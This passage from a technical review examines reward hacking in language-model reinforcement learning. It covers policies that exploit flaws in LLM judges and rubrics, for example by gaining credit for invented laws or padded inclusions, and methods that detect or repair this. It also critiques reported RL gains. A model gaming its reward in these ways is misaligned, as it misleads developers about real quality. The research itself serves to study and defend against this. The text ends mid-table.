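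The audit also covers only the policy as it was before training. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later exploited a second flaw, which the judge accepted more often than the first. In three of the runs with two planted flaws, the second flaw had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was below 1.5.

A search for known flaws will also miss new ones. For example, none of the 14 kinds covers a refusal that cites an invented rule. Repairing the judge doesn't remove this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning a judge to reject known exploits prevented all eight collapses in one study, but a new search found other short texts that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

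Watching the reward during training can't show whether the judge is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that even the complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts can't show this unless it includes some other evidence of correctness. The same judge would give the same verdicts, and training would proceed identically, whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. For the same reason, no penalty based only on the policy and the judge's rewards can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers.

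Their remedy is to obtain true labels for some accepted responses during training and use them to correct the updates. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness. Egashira and colleagues found that occasionally using a perfect checker also helped. Using it once every ten steps was enough when flaws only stalled training, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Such labels are easy to get for mathematics problems with known answers, but for essays or letters, people would have to keep judging new responses throughout training.

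## Rubrics as a substitute for a checker

When a judge gives an essay 7 out of 10, nobody can tell from the score what earned it, and a policy trained on such scores may find unintended ways to raise them. A rubric replaces the single score with a list of criteria written for one prompt, and the judge only decides whether the response meets each one. This makes an open-ended task look more like programming with a test suite. However, the judge may mark a criterion wrongly, and the list may leave out something that matters.

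Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A common form of the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Rubric criteria have positive weights for features a response should have and negative weights for features it should avoid. A response earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the feature.

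Suppose a rubric for the letter to the landlord gives 5 points for asking for the deposit, 3 for stating when the tenant moved out and 2 for citing the landlord's legal duty to return the money. A letter that meets the first two criteria scores 8/10, or 0.8. Adding a paragraph that cites a law raises the score to 1.0, even if the law doesn't exist. If the rubric also has a criterion with a weight of −4 for making a false claim, and a letter earns 4 points for avoiding one, the original letter scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14, or 0.86, and the letter with the invented law scores (5 + 3 + 2)/14, or 0.71.

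The penalty works here because it is larger than the 2 points the letter gains by citing an invented law. With a weight of −2, both letters would score 0.83, and with −1, the letter with the invented law would score higher. The criterion is also all or nothing, so a second false claim doesn't lower the score further. And the judge has to notice that the law is invented, which is harder than noticing that the letter cites a law.

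### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but paying experts to write them for tens of thousands of training prompts is expensive, so researchers often have models write them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a model to write criteria in several roles, including an educator and a domain expert with more than 15 years of experience. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge has access to these documents, but the policy doesn't. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way also improved its results on GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, which have answer keys. *Compute as Teacher*, described earlier, has a model write criteria from a combination of the policy's samples.

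In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) argue for rubrics written by experts. They work for Surge AI, which sells human-written training data and so has a commercial interest in the question.

Anyone who writes a rubric before seeing the responses may fail to anticipate their faults. *Into the Unknown* (2026) measured this by asking scientists to criticise AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, then checking whether the existing rubrics addressed each criticism. The rubrics covered 100% of the criticisms in a set of 41, 94% in a set of 133 and 75% in a set of 73. The last figure is uncertain, with an interval from 52% to 100%. Even when a rubric covers a fault, the judge could still mark the relevant criterion wrongly. Training on a rubric would probably lower its coverage, because the policy isn't penalised for faults the rubric misses.

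### Gains over a single overall score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, tested rubrics as a training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

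The researchers used these rubrics in two ways. In one, GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted sum of the marks. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second method did better overall. It beat training on 1-to-10 scores given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond.

These gains are relative. An earlier figure of 28% was a rise from 0.249 to 0.319, or seven percentage points, according to Scale AI's summary of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The winning method also still uses a single overall score, though from a judge that has read the criteria. Developers therefore can't see exactly which criteria earned the reward, as they can with a weighted sum.

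In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
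| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

A reference alone added 7.8 points to the plain score, a rubric alone added 8.1, and using both gave the best result. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method did significantly better than scoring against a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, at least when the model could see a good answer.

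A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the trained models, so some of the gains may reflect what that judge tends to accept. This is less of a concern for GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, but the gain there was smaller.

Scale AI and Meta have published work on training with rubrics, but they tested it on open Qwen models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the technique has contributed to any commercial assistant. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics both as a replacement for a checker and as an addition to one. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalise a faulty step that a reward for the final answer would miss. The survey cites a study in which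 combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Meta has also tried training without writing the criteria in advance. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* trains a reasoning model to supply the reward, and treats rubrics as a special case of this approach because the model can develop criteria while it reasons. This saves the work of writing criteria, but leaves experts no list to read and correct before training.

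### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from Scale AI, describes in detail how rubric training fails. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained once in each subject with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

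With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. To see how much of the new reward was unearned, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel models rejected. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject only the one with weight 3, the share is 30%.

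| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Repeating the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same rise, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

The share of new credits that are false can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling its judge. When real improvement slows, fewer new credits are genuine, so the judge's random changes of verdict make up a larger share of them. But HealthBench gives separate evidence of harm, because it uses physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In the run trained with the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached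 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases the judge credited a compound requirement that the response only partly met, as when a criterion asks for a deposit's amount and payment deadline and the letter gives only the amount. In 35% it credited something that the response implied but didn't state or support. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

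*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether a judge's credit depends on what a response contains. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for some criterion, deleting everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore made some difference, but usually didn't change the verdict.

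### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable it found those responses with and without the rubric. The difference is

$$\Delta=\text{average}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

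where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write what a rubric asks for without seeing it, Δ moves towards zero.

In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's reward kept rising until at or near the end, so it was no use for deciding when to stop training. But Δ can't detect a fault in the rubric, because it only compares the policy's behaviour with its behaviour when given the rubric.

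Before training, the model earned a panel score of 0.75 on medical prompts when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training never raised its score without the rubric to 0.75. Much of the model's initial shortfall therefore came from not knowing the rubric's criteria rather than from being unable to meet them.

The panel also makes mistakes. On separate responses that medical and science experts had marked, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the strong judge did, and some of the 15% to 21% of medical credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Requiring all three models to reject a credit makes wrong rejections less likely, but all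 three could make the same mistake.

### High rubric scores for worse answers

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models choose between responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge and responses from its original version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

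The judges without a rubric also scored each response from 1 to 7. The table compares scores before and after training, on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
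| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The trained model wrote more complete responses, but they were almost three times as long on the medical prompts and contained more false claims. The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. After training, responses met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

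This imbalance is hard to avoid. A rubric's author can list ten facts that an answer about high blood pressure should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. All the training rubrics used positive weights, even for criteria about avoiding errors, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". Using only positive weights makes little difference by itself, because the formula gives the same credit for avoiding an error however the criterion is worded. It matters more that such criteria carry only a small share of the weight.

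The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to make more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. If 5% of claims are false, for example, going from 20 claims to 60 raises the average number of errors from one to three. The researchers didn't retrain the model with more weight on avoiding errors, which would test the explanation directly.

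The 78.4% is less striking for three reasons. All the judges are models. When judging without a rubric, they were instructed to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction is reasonable in medicine, but it penalizes the kind of response that training had produced. Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run.

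The same comparison gave a weaker result on HealthBench, where a majority of the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. The paper links the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on things a response should avoid. But those weights can't explain why the policy's overall quality fell less, because the policy didn't train on them and judges without a rubric aren't shown them. Response length may explain more of the difference, because responses to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7.

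### Leaving out criteria at random

One response to these failures is to make each criterion a less reliable source of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three criteria. They score all samples for a prompt with the same shortened rubric, since otherwise one sample might score higher only because it drew easier criteria. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

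If a rubric repeats a requirement, removing criteria at random often leaves at least one copy in place. With three copies and a 50% chance of removing each, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A second version of the method groups similar criteria and removes them together, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' responses to new kinds of questions. The table shows the scores Claude gave on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. "Best" is the highest score during training, and "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

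| Model and test | Full rubric, best / late | About half removed, best / late |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 / 28.2 | 31.5 / 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 / 23.2 | 28.8 / 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 / 16.3 | 19.8 / 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 / 50.4 | 69.8 / 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 / 41.6 | 63.4 / 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 / 34.4 | 52.3 / 37.8 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline in most cases but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with about half of it removed. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with criteria removed. Removing criteria at random is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop training.

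It also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. In the letter example, with a longer rubric, leaving out the criterion about the landlord's legal duty removes the reward for the invented law at that step. But no step penalises the invention, so inventing the law still increases the average reward.

### Testing a rubric before training

A rubric's author can also look for missing criteria before the policy exploits them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one model attack a rubric by writing a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric requires only the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

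The researchers tested rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, measuring how often a rubric gave the better response the higher score. Their rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Accuracy was 72.8% when the model still wrote and examined responses but did not try to exploit the rubric, so the attempts to exploit it seem to improve accuracy. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

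The attacks reveal only flaws that the attacking model can exploit and the separate judge can detect. As with judges, a rubric that is accurate on existing responses may not stay accurate when it is used in training.

### Revising a rubric during training

Other methods revise a rubric after training the policy exposes its weaknesses. Fan and Yoon alternate between training the policy and revising its rubrics. For each criterion, a judge separately scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores, so 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 would earn 0.2. This should limit a problem they found in their deletion test, where responses received credit for content that was missing.

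After each stage, the method gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. A model may also clarify a criterion's wording, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a revision only if it preserves the original requirement and improves agreement with a separate set of reference judgements. This protects the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it also prevents the method from adding requirements that the first rubric missed.

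Compared with training on a fixed judge, the method improved accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. On HealthBench-Hard the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. Because PubMedQA has an answer key, the larger gains there are less likely to reflect only a judge's preferences. The method also trains on altered versions of each prompt and gives a reward when a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone, so the overall gains don't isolate the effect of revising the rubrics.

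In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model examines recent responses every five training steps and proposes changes to the criteria, to how the judge scores them or to how the scores are combined. The method tests each proposal on the same saved responses and adopts it only if it corrects the problem it targets without disturbing scores that were already sound. The trained policy scored 2.1 points higher than the untrained one on a writing benchmark and 4.8 points higher on a role-playing benchmark. Because models judge quality throughout this process, the reward could stay up to date with the policy while moving away from what people want.

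In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train against a model-based reward until further training begins to do harm. They then collect written feedback from experts on a small number of new responses, update the reward and continue training. This addresses faults that no model in the process would detect, but it requires experts throughout.

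### Learning criteria from expert writing

Meta's researchers tried to get expert judgement without asking experts for anything new. They reasoned that a sound rubric should score existing good human writing above a model's attempt at the same task. They announced the work in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes it in full.

Researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared the replacements with the originals. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which judged. With an ordinary model-written rubric, they preferred the replacement every time.

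The ordinary rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model could score well by packing a summary of the whole paper into the introduction, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards inclusion in medicine.

Li and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, keeping the version that put human sections furthest ahead of a model's. On five papers not used in the revisions, human sections went from 4.2 points behind to as much as 2.8 points ahead. The new criteria favoured a clear focus, economy and careful selection. They might only reward signs of human authorship, but the researchers found some evidence against this. Human sections led GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the papers were well written and by only 0.37 when they were poorly written.

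They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the first rubrics, learned new ones that exposed its remaining weaknesses, and trained it again. They used a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged these results on a scale that set the human sections' score to 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
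| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round shows how a model can learn one rubric at the expense of others. Its score rose by 2.9 points on the first set, fell by 3.4 on the second, and didn't change on the third. The second round reversed the drop. The final gain of 1.2 points on the third set is the best evidence in the table, because the model never trained on those rubrics. But on the second set, eight of the ten models in the full comparison scored above the human authors, which is the error that the method was meant to remove.

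Rubric scores also rose in story writing, from 2.8 to 8.2, but the trained model's average sentence length grew from 13 to 27 words, compared with 17 for human writers. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words and left the rubric score at 8.2, so the rubric score had not reflected a large change in style. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the judge they used in training, which was too weak to apply those rubrics well.

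According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta's Jason Weston announced the work by claiming "we've solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence is 38 blind comparisons. The researchers preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons, and its story continuations in 19 of 20. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% intervals for the trained model's win rate would run from 65% to 99% for papers and from 75% to almost 100% for stories.

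The larger problems are that the judges had developed the method and that they compared only the same 27-billion-parameter model's writing before and after training. The researchers knew their own papers well, which makes them good judges of whether a section fits. But they also knew which faults the method was supposed to remove, so they may have favoured the style it produces even without knowing which model wrote each version. The results therefore suggest that training improved the model's writing, but they don't show that it writes as well as the human authors or better than GPT-5.6. Testing that would require readers from outside Meta to compare its sections with the originals and with those of stronger models.

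## Which reported gains hold up

A trained model can beat its earlier version on a test without having become better at reasoning. The earlier version may have written its answers in a form the checker couldn't read, or both versions may have seen the questions before. A reported gain is more convincing the more of these five tests it passes:

1. The untrained model's score comes from settings that suit it.
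2. Training on a meaningless reward doesn't produce the same gain.
3. The gain appears on problems the model can't have memorised.
4. The model solves more problems, instead of only stating its answers better or settling on answers it already gave.
5. The gain extends beyond mathematics, to programming or open-ended work.

### The starting score

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models that were far below those measured by Qwen's developers or independent evaluators. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score when properly measured.

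Many of the better measurements came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who tested models with suitable prompts, tuned the settings for each model and repeated every test. The table compares their MATH-500 scores with the starting scores in one of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). The last column gives the standardised score of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

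| Untrained model | *Spurious Rewards* | Standardised | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% | 57.5% |

The first three starting scores are 15 to 23 points too low by this standard, which can make ordinary results look impressive. *RL for Reasoning in LLMs with One Training Example* reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%. Measured from the corrected starting score of 51.7%, the gain falls from 38 points to 22, and the final score is about the same as the instruction-tuned version's.

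A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about the critique pointed out a weakness in this correction. It compares an untrained model under one evaluation with a trained model under another, and a better evaluation might raise both scores by 15 points. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that all the models should ideally be retested the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained ones hadn't been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

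In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested trained models, though these had mostly learned from checked answers. Open-RS3's score on the 2024 AIME fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3's from 39.3% to 31.5%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% for Open-RS3 and 28.7% for the model it started from, so the gain from training essentially disappears. Other results held up. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron series scored 45.6% on the 2024 test, compared with a reported 48.1%, and 33.9% on the 2025 test, compared with a reported 33.3%.

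Chance alone can produce large differences on a test of 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw scores vary by up to 15 points between random seeds and by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

The same correction applies to TTRL, the method that trains on majority votes. Its reported gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are measured from baselines of 46.7% on MATH-500 and 12.9% on the 2024 AIME, but the untrained model's standardised scores are 64.3% and 20.7%. If the trained model's scores are right, the gains shrink from 37 points to 19 on MATH-500 and from 27 to about 20 on the AIME, so the low baselines explain only part of the reported gains.

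### Training on meaningless rewards

*Spurious Rewards* describes a control that avoids the baseline problem. Shao and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards and tested every version in the same way, so any error in the starting score cancels when they compare one reward with another. They used GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward:

- The majority-vote reward used labels fixed in advance by 64 samples from the untrained model.
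- The incorrect reward used only questions on which that vote was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave the wrong answer.
- The format reward went to any response that put something in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer.
- The random reward was a coin flip.

The table gives MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column subtracts the standardised starting score of 64.3%. Graphcore Research made the same rough correction in a summary of the paper.

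| Reward | Final score | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Training with the majority vote scored 5.7 points higher than training with the coin flip. That difference is a better estimate of what the model learned from the votes than the reported gain of 27.1 points. With 500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the vote probably helped. The 2-point gap between training with the vote and training with true answers could be chance.

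Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of training on random rewards to GRPO's clipping, the rule that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. Random rewards should otherwise teach the model nothing, because their advantages average to zero. If the limit is 20%, a token with an old probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06. Past that point, further rewards no longer raise the token's probability but penalties still lower it, so random rewards tend to push it back down. This doesn't happen to a token with an old probability of 0.9, which can't reach the limit because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Over many updates, this difference strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

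Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem. When there were two equally good actions, GRPO training favoured whichever was more likely at the start. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and the result varied with the random seed.

Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards that changed this habit, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

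Much of this gain doesn't need training. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the model scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with Qwen's default prompt, reaching 68.8%. That is only two points below the result of training with coin-flip rewards.

Rewarding true answers still raised accuracy when Shao and colleagues gave no reward to any response containing Python, but the format reward stopped helping. When they trained the model on true answers without this restriction, the share of responses containing code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

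The effect also depends on the model. The incorrect and format rewards improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, but the meaningless rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo showed clear improvement only when the rewards were based on true answers. Shao and colleagues then tried TTRL on ten models and found consistent gains for Qwen but, with few exceptions, none for the other families.

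That conflicts with TTRL's own results, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The two studies also disagree on this model's starting score, which *Spurious Rewards* puts at 36.8%. Plain voting also improved a Llama model in the experiments on CoVerRL, a method that trains a solver and verifier together. It gained 7.2 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 13.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. Votes therefore seem to provide useful information for training Llama, but results on Qwen alone overstate how much.

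Confidence rewards need this control even more. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4% on MATH-500 from an entropy term alone, with no reward for its answers. That term trains the model to be less certain, the opposite of what confidence rewards do. If both improve the same model, a gain from confidence rewards is poor evidence that confident answers are more likely to be correct.

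The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends meaningless rewards as a standard control. Few of the experiments on votes, confidence and judges include this control. Gorbett and Shirazi tested something similar, a verifier with random weights. It produced more than a quarter of the best real verifier's gain over a 50% win rate, so that part of the gain didn't depend on the verifier's training.

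### Problems the model may have seen

Another possible explanation for the Qwen models' unusual response to bad rewards is that their training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models the first part of a benchmark problem and having them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct missing parts of MATH-500 problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given the first 40% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word, and then solved it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B did neither. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that on a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate dropped to zero and its accuracy to 2%.

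Tu and colleagues used the same method on more models. Given only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% correctly, close to its 64.3% with the whole problem, while a Llama 3 model answered 2.8% correctly. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AIME is much harder than MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 8.7% for this model on the full problems, or fewer than three of the 30, so a score near zero on partial ones would be unsurprising even without memorisation. The MATH-500 result is harder to explain without memorisation. If the problems simply had predictable endings, Llama should have guessed more of them. Tu and colleagues also ran the test on factual questions and found no consistent advantage for Qwen, so its models aren't simply better at completing text.

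Almost any training that strengthens a model's habits can make it produce a solution it has memorised. Bad rewards could therefore work on memorised problems but should fail on new ones. To test this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* trained models with rewards like those in *Spurious Rewards*, plus an inverted reward that gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one.

Shao and colleagues' results mostly fit that prediction. On the 2024 AIME, rewards based on true answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, and the random, incorrect and format rewards each raised it by about 10. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, true answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards, including majority vote, changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

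Training a model on checked answers doesn't guarantee a gain on new problems. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way, scored 28.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from 20.7% before training. On the 2025 AIME it scored 8.8%, compared with 8.7% before training.

Memorised text is probably not the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model reciting stored answers couldn't do. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story. The model may have learned a procedure for problems worded in a certain way rather than a general ability.

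Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that meaningless rewards can help even without contamination, and propose a mathematical model of how. They agree that clipping makes the policy more certain under such rewards, but find that greater certainty isn't enough to improve it. As evidence that their training data was uncontaminated, they note that the datasets don't appear in the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. Copies of the problems could still have reached the model from elsewhere, which a completion test could help check.

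*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) disagrees, arguing that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall in specific layers. But it treats questions as leaked if the model answered them incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. If training taught the model to solve some of them, this would count that new ability as memory. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting results to differences in how well a model already fits the task.

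The gains from self-checking on Countdown are hard to attribute to memorised solutions, because a program can generate as many new puzzles as researchers need. The gains from voting on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 models are the least secure, because the baselines were low, random rewards also raise the models' scores, and the models have memorised some of the problems.

### Stating an answer, settling on one and solving more problems

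A score can rise because the model has learned to put its answers in the format the checker accepts. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. The study trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter responses, without using correct answers, and marked the same MATH-500 responses with three programs. The first accepts only a final line that begins with "Answer:". The second also accepts a boxed answer. The third reads boxed answers and recognises equivalent expressions, such as 0.5 and ½.

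| Checker | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
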